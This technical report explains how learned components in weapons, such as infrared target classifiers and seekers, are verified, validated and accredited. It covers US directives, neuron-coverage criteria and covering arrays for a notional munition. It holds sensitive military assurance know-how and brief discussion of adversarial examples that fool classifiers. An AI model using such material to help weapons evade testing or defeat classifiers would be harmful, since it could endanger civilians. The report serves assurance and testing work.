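# Verification, Validation and Accreditation Methods for Machine-Learning Components in Weapons

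## What it means to verify, validate and accredit a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. In weapons, such components recognise targets, guide munitions and fly uncrewed aircraft. A target classifier takes an infrared, radar or camera image and returns a label such as "tank" or "lorry". A munition's seeker is the sensor and computer in its nose that find the target, and a learned tracker in the seeker can follow one vehicle among several while the munition steers towards it. A learned flight policy turns an aircraft's sensor readings into control commands many times a second. Most of these components are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs many examples through the network and adjusts the parameters until the outputs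 are right.

Armed forces want evidence that a component meets its specification before they put it into operational use. Verification, validation and accreditation are the processes for producing and judging that evidence. Engineers have long applied these processes to ordinary software and simulations, but several of the assumptions they relied on do not hold for learned components.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, lists functions that a weapon may automate while an operator still chooses the target. They include finding, tracking, identifying and ranking potential targets, timing the shot, and homing in at the end. Work on such functions is under way. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes a survey of Pentagon AI projects by the Government Accountability Office,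 which audits federal agencies for Congress. The projects included weapons for target recognition and for countering camouflage, and officials said that the department's AI work does not always follow its own guidelines closely.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues for a broader definition of a weapon. It would count the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, alongside the drone or munition that delivers the force. If the Pentagon accepted that definition, its testing rules for weapons would probably apply to a lot of software in command posts.

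### The terms

Verification is checking that a component meets its written specification. Validation is checking that a component, model or dataset is good enough for its real use. Accreditation is an official decision that a model, simulation, dataset or component is acceptable for a stated use.

A component can pass verification but fail validation when its specification is wrong. Suppose the specification for a munition's classifier requires it to tell tanks from lorries in clear daylight, and it does so almost perfectly, so it passes verification. If the army means to fire the munition at night, the classifier may still be useless, and further checks against the specification would not reveal this. Accreditation is an official's decision, after reviewing the evidence and its gaps, to accept the risk of relying on the component for one purpose.

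In US defence usage, accreditation formally applies to models, simulations and their associated data. DoD Instruction 5000.61 governs this process and ties each accreditation to a specific purpose. A test office that accredited an infrared scene generator for testing seekers against vehicles in the desert would have to reassess it before using it for ships. Finished weapons are approved through other processes, such as safety certification and the decision to field them.

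People speak loosely of accrediting a component, a mistake that the word "model" makes easy. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that a model in machine learning differs from a model in "modeling and simulation". A simulation represents something else, and an official can ask how faithfully it does so, whereas the trained network in a seeker is itself the article that will be used in combat.

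"Validation" also has a different meaning in machine learning, where "validation data" are examples that engineers hold back during training and use to tune the network's settings. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, follows that usage, and its validation datasets come from the same population as the training data. A good score on them is therefore no evidence that the component is fit for use somewhere the training data did not come from.

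The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a component has to work and for which its makers claim evidence. For a classifier, it might include certain ranges, backgrounds and hours of the day. Good test results inside the envelope are only weak evidence of performance outside it, so a classifier that recognizes tanks on sand may fail to recognize them in snow. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI in national security, defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers can measure reliability once they have fixed the envelope, but robustness is much harder to measure because nobody can list every condition outside it.

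A test oracle is the means of deciding whether a test output is correct. On a test range this is simple, because the crew that parked a bus there knows it is a bus. For recorded images, the oracle is usually a person who labelled them, and people, like the learned component, can mislabel blurred infrared images. If one label in a hundred is wrong, testers cannot use those labels as they are to show an error rate of one in a thousand.

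Flight policies pose a worse oracle problem because many of them learn by reinforcement learning, in which training rewards the component for reaching a goal through a sequence of choices. The Department of Defense guidebook explains that in supervised learning, the usual way to train a classifier, every input has a known correct output, but reinforcement learning doesn't provide one for each choice. A tester can see that the aircraft hit the ground but may not be able to tell which of the previous thousand commands was the mistake.

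Engineers do developmental testing while a system is being developed, when there is still time to fix the problems they find. In operational testing, real users try the system in realistic conditions before it is fielded. The guidebook came from the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments, and the manual came from its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The division between the two kinds of testing is less clear for learned components than for, say, a new rocket motor. Developers refine a network repeatedly, so the guidebook advises involving test teams from the beginning.

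### Why assurance methods for ordinary software fall short

In conventional safety-critical software, reviewers can trace a requirement to particular lines of code. If a missile must not arm within 200 metres of its launcher, they can find the lines that compare the distance with 200, check the comparison and test both branches. A neural network's code, by contrast, is a short routine that multiplies and adds arrays of numbers, and the same routine could run a network that looks for tumours. The parameters determine the network's behaviour, and nobody can identify the ones that implement "do not label a bus as a target". Computer-vision networks may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense guidebook, and those parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem.

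The difficulty comes from learning, not from AI as such. Standard software testing applies to "procedural AI", the guidebook's term for expert systems, search routines and other hand-coded programs.

For learned components the guidebook gives five reasons why traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible in many cases:

- Outputs are unpredictable in practice.
- The model is sensitive to small changes in its input.
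- Some models are complex and opaque.
- The parameter spaces have very many dimensions.
- Outputs depend on the training data in complex ways.

The guidebook later makes a stronger point, that these factors undermine the ability to generalise from particular tests. Nobody tests ordinary software exhaustively either; testers run a few cases and draw a conclusion about many. With ordinary software, the readable logic justifies that step. If the arming code works at 150 metres and at 250, and the only branch is at 200, it will work at 160. A learned component lacks that justification, and each of the five reasons removes a different part of it.

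Sensitivity to small changes in input is the easiest to see. An engineer who has tested a fin actuator at 20 degrees and at 30 can usually assume that it will behave much the same at 25. A network can label one image correctly and get another wrong when the two differ by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an adversary can search for such changes. Correct results on two images therefore don't show that the network will label an image between them correctly. Testers also can't try every possible image. An infrared image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 grey levels for each pixel, has about 10 to the power 9,864 possible values. Nearly all of those are meaningless noise, but nobody has a formula that separates the meaningful ones from the rest.

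Ordinary software has no real counterpart to a learned component's dependence on training data. If every tank in the training images stood in noon sun and every lorry in evening shade, the network may learn to tell noon from evening instead of tanks from lorries. It could then score perfectly on held-back images from the same collection and still fail to recognise a tank at dusk. Examining the dataset might reveal this problem, but reading the code would not, so evidence about the data is part of the evidence about the component.

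Training is also partly random, so several runs on the same data can produce different models, and the Department of Defense manual requires test planners to allow for this. Test results therefore apply to the set of parameters that was tested and do not automatically apply to the next set produced by the same training procedure. The parameters may change again before they are installed in the weapon, because engineers often compress or convert a network to fit the onboard computer. The manual has testers consider the effects of those changes as well. The guidebook names the rapid pace of configuration changes as a complication beyond the five.

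Much of the established practice still applies to the parts around the network, such as the camera driver, the fuze logic and the data link. For the network itself, the guidebook recommends supplementing physical testing with mathematical proof. It also recommends that testers ask early whether a requirement is testable in practice, because even a clear requirement can demand a test programme that no one could run.

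### The rules that create the demand for evidence

The central US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and mines. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator action. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

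A weapon whose seeker uses a learned classifier can be semi-autonomous or autonomous. If an operator selects a particular formation of tanks and the classifier helps the munition home in on them, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the munition to look for any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific group under the directive. Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as operator-supervised systems that defend bases against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of those waivers, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* summarises the provision.

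The directive requires both kinds of weapon to go through "rigorous" verification and validation and realistic developmental and operational testing, whatever route the programme takes through the acquisition system. The results have to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as anticipated against an adversary who adapts, that it will operate only within the time and area its commander intended, and that it is robust against failure. The directive does not put a figure on sufficient confidence. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and in practice a programme needs a number in its own requirements before anyone can test against it.

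Two of its provisions are hard to satisfy together for a learned component. Testers must confirm that the autonomy algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new input data. After initial operational testing, further changes must go through appropriate verification, validation and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Retraining a network is such a change, so a team that wants to retrain every month needs evidence it can renew just as often. It therefore cannot rely on a long campaign of live firings each time.

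On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Its memorandum uses the administration's current names, Department of War and Secretary of War, while the directive, the manual and the guidebook still use Department of Defense. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing, verification and validation. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he wanted answers by 26 June, and the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described the update as forthcoming. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear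 from public reporting whether a new text has appeared.

The same memorandum may affect the methods more directly, because it gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standardised methods for testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI in national security. White House officials review the methods before any are published, and some may stay classified.

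DoD Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024 and turns general policy into procedures for operational testing and for live-fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality. Its most concrete requirements concern data. Developers and testers share one test dataset so that both measure the network in the same way. Testers also keep an independent test dataset, which shares no examples with the other datasets and which developers never see. This independent set must be operationally representative, allow for spurious inputs, and include kinds of examples absent from training. The Department of Defense also requires testing the network inside the complete weapon, with its other components and human operators, because a network that performs well alone may perform badly on images from the weapon's actual camera.

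The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI; the department intends to add them when test procedures mature. It therefore covers a target classifier but not a flight policy trained by reinforcement learning. Directive 3000.09 would still cover an armed aircraft that uses such a policy, so the aircraft's testers would have to produce evidence without a detailed procedure for doing so.

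The British counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published its first part, a directive, in November 2024. It applies to AI across the ministry, including weapons, and covers governance, development and assurance throughout a system's life.

### A notional classifier

This report compares the methods using a hypothetical munition that carries an infrared camera and a neural network that labels each vehicle as a target or not a target. Six factors, which are conditions that testers vary, describe the munition's operating envelope. The values a factor takes are called its levels.

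| Factor | Levels | Number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | tank, rocket launcher, civilian lorry, bus | 4 |
| Aspect (the side facing the seeker) | front, rear, left, right | 4 |
| Background | sand, grass, forest edge, town street | 4 |
| Range | short, medium, long | 3 |
| Time of day | midday, dusk, night | 3 |
| Smoke | absent, present | 2 |

Multiplying the levels gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,152 conditions. The lorry and the bus are not legitimate targets, so a false target can occur in half of them (576). The table does not include snow or rain, so even a perfect record across all the conditions would leave the classifier's behaviour in either unknown.

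The classifier must wrongly label a non-target as a target at a rate of no more than one in 1,000 presentations, and testers must show this at 95% confidence. This confidence level means that if the true error rate were higher than one in 1,000, the test procedure would pass the classifier at most 5% of the time.

A presentation is one vehicle coming before the seeker and receiving one final label. The requirement has to include this unit of measurement because a camera running at 30 frames a second takes 300 images of a vehicle in ten seconds. If the one-in-1,000 limit applied to each frame and errors were independent, the chance of at least one false label in those ten seconds would be about 26%.

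One weakness of the requirement is that a classifier that never labels anything a target would meet it perfectly. The Department of Defense directive rules out this solution, because it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level "while meeting mission objectives", and a weapon that never engages meets no mission objectives. A real specification would also set a minimum rate for recognising true targets.

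The other weakness is that the limit of one error in 1,000 is an average. Suppose the 576 non-target conditions come up equally often, and the classifier mistakes half the buses for targets in one condition but makes no errors in the other 575. That condition might be a bus seen from behind at dusk, through smoke, at long range, against a forest edge. The classifier would average 0.87 errors per 1,000 presentations, which is within the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often buses appear in that condition in a war, which tests on a range cannot measure.

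Each of the available methods answers a different question about a classifier like this one:

- Coverage criteria: how much of the software, and of the activity inside the network, have the tests exercised?
- Combinatorial testing: have the tests included every pair or triple of levels, such as night with smoke, without running all 1,152 conditions?
- Designed experiments: how does the error rate change with range, smoke and the other factors, alone and together?
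- Scenario search: which simulated situations make the component fail?
- Statistical demonstration: after a given number of trials and errors, how high could the true error rate still be?
- Rare-failure estimation: can simulation and careful sampling support a claim about a very low error rate with fewer live trials?
- Formal verification: does a property hold for every input in a defined set, for instance every slight alteration of one image?
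- Run-time assurance: if the component goes wrong in operation, will a trusted monitor notice and take over in time?
- Accreditation: are the simulations, the data and the component acceptable to the responsible official for the stated use?

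## Coverage of a neural network's code and neurons

A coverage criterion defines what a set of tests must exercise to count as adequate. Software engineers have long applied such criteria to program code, and since 2017 researchers have been developing equivalents for the internals of neural networks.

Civil aviation has some of the strictest rules for code. Its main software standard, DO-178C, requires more test coverage for software whose failure would be more severe. If a failure would be major, the tests must run every statement at least once, which is called statement coverage. If it would be hazardous, the tests must also exercise both outcomes of each decision in the code, which is roughly what programmers call branch coverage. If it could be catastrophic, the standard adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which concerns the separate conditions inside each decision.

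Suppose a missile should arm only if it is more than 200 metres from its launcher and has received an arming signal. One test at 300 metres with the signal on runs every statement, including the one that arms the warhead. Branch coverage also needs a test in which the missile doesn't arm, such as a run at 100 metres with the signal off. But if the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", both tests would still pass, because the two operators give the same result when the conditions are both true or both false.

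MC/DC would expose the mistake. It requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself while the other stays fixed:

| Test | Beyond 200 metres | Arming signal | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | arms |
| 2 | no | yes | does not arm |
| 3 | yes | no | does not arm |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in distance, and tests 1 and 3 only in the signal. If the code used "or", the missile would arm in all three. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ.

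Engineers working to DO-178C write their tests from the requirements, then measure coverage to find what the tests missed. If a line never ran, an engineer can read it and work out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the line shouldn't be there.

### Why a network's code reaches full coverage so soon

The code that turns an image into a label contains very few decisions. The most common one is in a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Processing an image sends thousands of numbers through ReLU, some positive and some negative, so a single image normally exercises both branches.

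*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that did jobs such as recognising handwritten digits, steering cars and detecting malicious files. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code for all 15 networks, and one input was enough for most of them.

Those ten inputs would also cover 100% of the code in a network with random parameters, so full code coverage gives almost no evidence about what a network learned.

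### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. A neuron is a small computing unit that takes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, applies a function such as ReLU and passes on the result, which is its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input:

NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

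T is the set of test inputs, N is the set of neurons, out(n, x) is the activation of neuron n on input x, and t is the threshold. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all" inputs, but the text makes clear that one is enough.)

Suppose a tiny classifier has five neurons and testers show it two images:

| Image | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 | n5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank at midday | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
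| Bus at dusk | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0, the tank activates n1, n2 and n5, so coverage is 3/5, or 60%. The bus adds n3 and raises coverage to 80%. With a threshold of 0.5, the tank activates only n1 and n5 and the bus adds nothing, so coverage stays at 40%. The calculation uses no labels, so the figures would be the same if the classifier had mistaken the bus for a tank.

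The threshold matters at least as much on real networks. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of unaltered test images on eight networks. Coverage averaged 85.6% at a threshold of 0 and 1.2% at a threshold of 0.75. Nobody has a principled way to choose between those figures, and a tester can't convert either into a bound on the error rate.

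Neuron coverage is somewhat related to what a network has learned. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

They also used the measure to guide a search for errors. Their program takes several networks trained for the same task and an image on which the networks agree. It then adjusts the image step by step to try to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. Disagreement between networks acts as the test oracle, so nobody has to label the new images. The search found thousands of errors. In one case, a driving network handled a road scene correctly but steered towards the guardrail after the program darkened the image slightly.

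Neuron coverage's contribution to that success is less clear. In three trials on images of digits, adding the coverage goal raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and cut the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%, but the images ended up 7 to 30% further from their starting points, measured in pixel values. Pei and colleagues valued this variety because many disagreements can share one cause. But pixel distance is a rough proxy for variety of causes, since a large change to an image may still trigger the same mistake.

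### Finer criteria

A few images can activate nearly every neuron if the threshold is low, so later researchers looked for stricter criteria. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) records the lowest and highest activation of each neuron on the training data. Its k-multisection coverage divides that range into k equal sections and measures the share that the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, activations of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five sections, so coverage is 40%.

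Other criteria in the set count different things:

- Neuron boundary coverage counts activations below the training minimum or above the training maximum.
- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the maximum.
- Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer.

Full boundary coverage is often impossible because ReLU never outputs a negative number. If a neuron's minimum output in training was zero, no test input can produce a lower one.

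Ma and colleagues tested the criteria by adding adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network fail. On one digit-recognition network, the additions raised 10,000-section coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% and boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%. They concluded that higher coverage might indicate a better chance of finding defects. However, they compared 10,000 original images with a combined set of 20,000. Each image can reach only one section of each neuron's range, so doubling the number of images could raise 10,000-section coverage even if the new images were unaltered.

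*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts MC/DC by treating a neuron in one layer as a decision and the neurons in the layer before as its conditions. Its sign-sign coverage requires two inputs between which one condition neuron switches on or off, no other neuron in its layer switches, and the decision neuron switches too. Three companion criteria replace one or both switches with a large change in value. Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the British Ministry of Defence's research arm.

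Their own worked example shows that a pair of neurons can count as covered even when the first didn't cause the second to switch. Call the three condition neurons A, B and C, and the decision neuron D. D's value before ReLU is 2A − 7B + C, and a value of 0 counts as on in their definitions. Between the two inputs, A goes from 0.4 to off, B goes from 0 to 2 and so stays on, and C stays off. D drops from 0.8 to −14 and switches off, so the pair A and D counts as covered. But the whole −14 comes from B. If only A had changed, D would have been 0 and stayed on. Real MC/DC holds the other conditions fixed, whereas this version only requires them to stay on or stay off.

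Sun and colleagues proved that sign-sign coverage is at least as demanding as neuron coverage. On ten small digit networks, their test generator reached 86.7% to 100% sign-sign coverage, and 5.8% to 18.9% of the input pairs it produced were adversarial examples. The generator searched for the smallest change to an image that would satisfy each condition, which is also a good way to find adversarial examples, so the search may have contributed as much as the criterion to finding them.

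Surprise adequacy measures how differently a network behaves on a new input than on its training data. Kim (2018) proposed it in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two ways to calculate it. Testers record the neuron activations for each image as a list of numbers, then either estimate how likely the new image's list is, given the training images' lists, or calculate its distance from them. To measure coverage, they divide the range of surprise into intervals and count how many the tests reach. A good test input should be surprising, but not so surprising that it is irrelevant to the task.

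Kim reported that retraining on images chosen by their surprise scores improved accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%. For the notional munition, engineers could use high scores to decide which of 50,000 unlabelled infrared images to label first, but the scores would not show whether the classifier had got those images right.

### Does internal coverage predict faults?

Much of the early evidence for structural coverage criteria came from adversarial examples. Li and colleagues disputed that evidence in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). The criteria divide a network's possible behaviour into many small regions. Adversarial examples occur throughout those regions, but natural images are very sparse in them. A search for inputs that reach new regions will therefore keep finding adversarial examples, but that is little reason to expect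 it to find natural images that the network misclassifies. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) reported that existing studies had found no significant correlation between coverage and the number of misclassified inputs in a test set.

A weapon's classifier may err because an enemy has painted vehicles to fool it or because a bus looks like a tank at dusk, and both kinds of error matter. The coverage criteria were meant to help with both, but the evidence that they do is weakest for the second kind.

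Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a larger experiment with adversarial attacks. They modified two standard attack algorithms by adding a term that rewards more even activation across a layer, which raises neuron coverage. They used the modified algorithms to generate 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. They then calculated the correlation between coverage and attack success rate for each network and attack at four thresholds, which gave 64 correlations. Thirty-three were negative, and only two were both strong and positive. Those two came from the same network under the same attack. At a threshold of 0.2, that network's correlation fell from 0.76 under that attack to −0.16 under the other.

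As the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. Some of the fall in attack success may be an artefact of the design, because optimising for two goals leaves less room to improve either. But the experiment is still strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target for generating tests, which is the use Harel-Canada and colleagues warned about, though they did not call the measure useless. A separate study reported a similar finding in its title, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

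Defenders of the criteria reasonably reply that error counts are a poor way to compare test sets. If a test set makes a classifier fail on 40 images of buses at dusk for the same reason, it has exposed one fault, and a test set that exposes five different faults once each may be more useful. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* therefore groups errors by likely cause before comparing test sets. Defenders also reply that coverage has uses beyond finding errors. Sun and colleagues wanted it to help developers compare networks and analyse their internal structure. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggested that structural criteria were more likely than others to enter certification procedures. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction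 Testing*, did find a correlation between coverage and errors on natural images, but they measured coverage of input conditions, not of neurons.

This work is several years old, but the research has continued. In 2023 Yuan and colleagues introduced Neural Coverage, which uses no thresholds and measures how widely the activations in each layer spread and how they vary together. It outperformed older criteria in their experiments. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still uses neuron, layer and MC/DC measures.

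Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, found that Yuan and colleagues' variance-based measure lacks basic properties of a coverage criterion. Adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but two more tests at +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that lowers the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues measured differences of up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

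Kim, that critique's lead author, also proposed surprise adequacy and doesn't reject coverage in general. Kim and colleagues argue that coverage differs from fault-finding. A test set made up entirely of adversarial examples could find many faults while leaving most ordinary inputs untested.

Harel-Canada and colleagues note that code coverage, like neuron coverage, may not correlate with defect detection. But an engineer can trace a missed line of code back to a requirement, which isn't possible for a neuron that never activated. The neuron might respond to snow, a camera fault or nothing in particular, so a tester doesn't know what to photograph next to activate it. Until someone can say what a missed neuron represents, internal coverage is at best a research aid for picking inputs to examine, and I would give it little weight as evidence that a weapon's classifier meets its specification.

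### What code coverage still does

Code coverage remains fully useful for the software around the network. The notional munition might engage only if the network's label is "target", its confidence is above a set level and the vehicle is inside the authorised area. MC/DC needs as few as four tests for this three-condition decision. Testers can feed in the label and confidence directly, without an image. If the tests pass, the munition acts correctly on the label it receives, but the label itself may still be wrong.

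Mistakes in this surrounding code can cause failures even when the network is good. Suppose the camera has a night mode, and a separate branch of code rescales its pixel values to the range used in training. If every test used daytime images, a coverage report would show that the branch never ran. Without the report, an error there could go unnoticed until the weapon was first fired at night. Coverage reports can also reveal untested code for rejecting a corrupted frame or handling a lost data link, which may run only when something has already gone wrong.

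Code coverage is useful for the inference routine too, although it doesn't test the network itself. General-purpose libraries support many kinds of layer, but a classifier uses only a few. Coverage analysis finds the code for the unused kinds, so that engineers can remove it or show that it can't run in flight.

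## Combinatorial testing and coverage of operating conditions

Testers can also measure coverage outside the network by counting the operating conditions their tests include. Each test is then a list of values, one per factor, such as a bus seen from behind at night through smoke. A t-way combination is one choice of values for t factors, so "night with smoke" is a two-way combination and "bus at night with smoke" is a three-way one. In combinatorial testing, testers choose a fairly small set of tests that includes every two-way combination, or every three-way one.

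### Why small combinations expose most software faults

Combinatorial testing relies on an empirical finding about ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

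One study analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for handling scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. Of 342 medical device recalls, 109 had enough detail to analyse. Tests of every pair of settings would have caught 97% of the flaws in those 109, and no failure needed more than four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where it exposed over 80% of the flaws in the plans the software produced but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

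If no failure depends on more than t factors, and each factor has only a few distinct values, testing every t-way combination is as good as testing everything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the observation that failures usually depend on only a few factors the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations for strong assurance.

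Combinatorial testing can require far fewer tests than exhaustive testing because each test covers many combinations at once. A device with 20 inputs and ten values for each has 10²⁰ possible settings. Kuhn and colleagues reported that 180 tests could cover every pair of input values, and estimated that about 20,000 could cover every four-way combination.

### A covering array for the notional classifier

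A covering array is a table of tests in which every t-way combination appears at least once. For the notional classifier, the six factors have 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and 2 levels. The number of combinations for a pair of factors is the product of their numbers of levels, so target type and aspect have 16, and range and smoke have 6. The 15 pairs of factors have 165 two-way combinations in total.

Each test includes 15 of them, one for each pair of factors. If no combination ever repeated, 11 tests would be enough. But target type and aspect alone have 16 combinations and a test can include only one of those, so the minimum is 16. This array reaches it:

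| Test | Target type | Aspect | Background | Range | Time | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tank | front | sand | short | night | present |
| 2 | tank | rear | grass | medium | midday | present |
| 3 | tank | left | forest edge | long | dusk | absent |
| 4 | tank | right | town street | short | night | absent |
| 5 | rocket launcher | front | grass | long | dusk | present |
| 6 | rocket launcher | rear | sand | long | night | absent |
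| 7 | rocket launcher | left | town street | medium | midday | present |
| 8 | rocket launcher | right | forest edge | short | midday | absent |
| 9 | lorry | front | forest edge | medium | night | absent |
| 10 | lorry | rear | town street | short | dusk | absent |
| 11 | lorry | left | sand | medium | midday | present |
| 12 | lorry | right | grass | long | dusk | present |
| 13 | bus | front | town street | long | midday | absent |
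| 14 | bus | rear | forest edge | long | night | present |
| 15 | bus | left | grass | short | night | absent |
| 16 | bus | right | sand | medium | dusk | present |

These 16 tests cover fewer than half of the 718 three-way combinations. The three factors with four levels each have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, so three-way coverage needs at least 64 tests, and a well-chosen 64 are enough. Four-way coverage, the lowest strength in NIST's recommendation, needs at least 192. That is a sixth of the 1,152 tests needed to cover everything, a much smaller reduction than in the example with 20 inputs, because the method reduces testing most when there are many factors.

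Suppose the classifier mistakes a bus for a target only when it sees the bus from behind at dusk. The array has one rear view of a bus, in test 14, and that test is at night, so the classifier could pass all 16 tests and still have the fault. A three-way array would include this combination. If the fault also required smoke, long range and a forest edge, only the full set of 1,152 tests would be guaranteed to include it.

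### Measuring the coverage of a dataset

Testers of a learned component often inherit images collected for another purpose. They can still count the combinations of operating conditions that those images cover. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, reports a similar count for spacecraft software with 82 variables and 7,489 existing tests. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests included every possible pair of values. Because no variable had more than six values, a few dozen purpose-built tests could in principle have covered every pair of values for every pair of variables.

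The t-way combinatorial coverage of a dataset D is the share of possible combinations that appear in it:

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

Dᵗ is the set of different t-way combinations in the dataset, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a measure for comparing two datasets, called set difference combinatorial coverage:

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

Tᵗ \ Sᵗ contains the combinations that appear in T but not in S. If S is the training data and T is data from a new place, a score of 0 means S contains every combination found in the new place, and a score of 1 means S contains none of them.

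Here is a small example with three two-level factors, which have 3 × 4 = 12 possible pairs:

| Dataset | Vehicle | Time | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | tank | day | absent |
| Training | tank | night | present |
| Training | bus | day | absent |
| Training | bus | day | present |
| New place | bus | night | present |
| New place | tank | night | absent |
| New place | tank | day | absent |

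The training data contain three of the four pairs of vehicle and time, all four pairs of vehicle and smoke, and three of the four pairs of time and smoke. Two-way coverage is therefore 10 of the 12 pairs, or 83%. The missing pairs are "bus at night" and "night without smoke".

The new place has eight different pairs, two of which are missing from training, so SDCC²(new place, training) is 2/8, or 25%. Reversing the order gives an SDCC²(training, new place) of 40%, because four of the ten training pairs don't occur in the new place.

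The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage. The only night image in training shows a tank, so a network could learn that anything at night is a target. A tester who sees "bus at night" on the list knows what to photograph next. The calculation requires only a description of each image, not access to the network. Cody and colleagues point out that this suits governments, which often buy models without the rights to inspect them.

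### Aircraft in Northern and Southern California

Lanus and colleagues illustrated their measure with a network that decides whether a satellite image contains an aircraft. A network trained on images of Southern California lost accuracy on images of Northern California, but one trained on Northern images lost none on Southern images. This is surprising because the Southern set was nearly twice as large, with 21,151 images to the Northern set's 10,849, according to *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech.

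*Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, a set of project slides by Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020), gives the underlying counts. The factors were 12 colour statistics, such as average brightness, each divided into three bins. The team paired each bin with each of the two labels, "plane" and "no plane", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The Southern images included 60 of these combinations and the Northern images 67.

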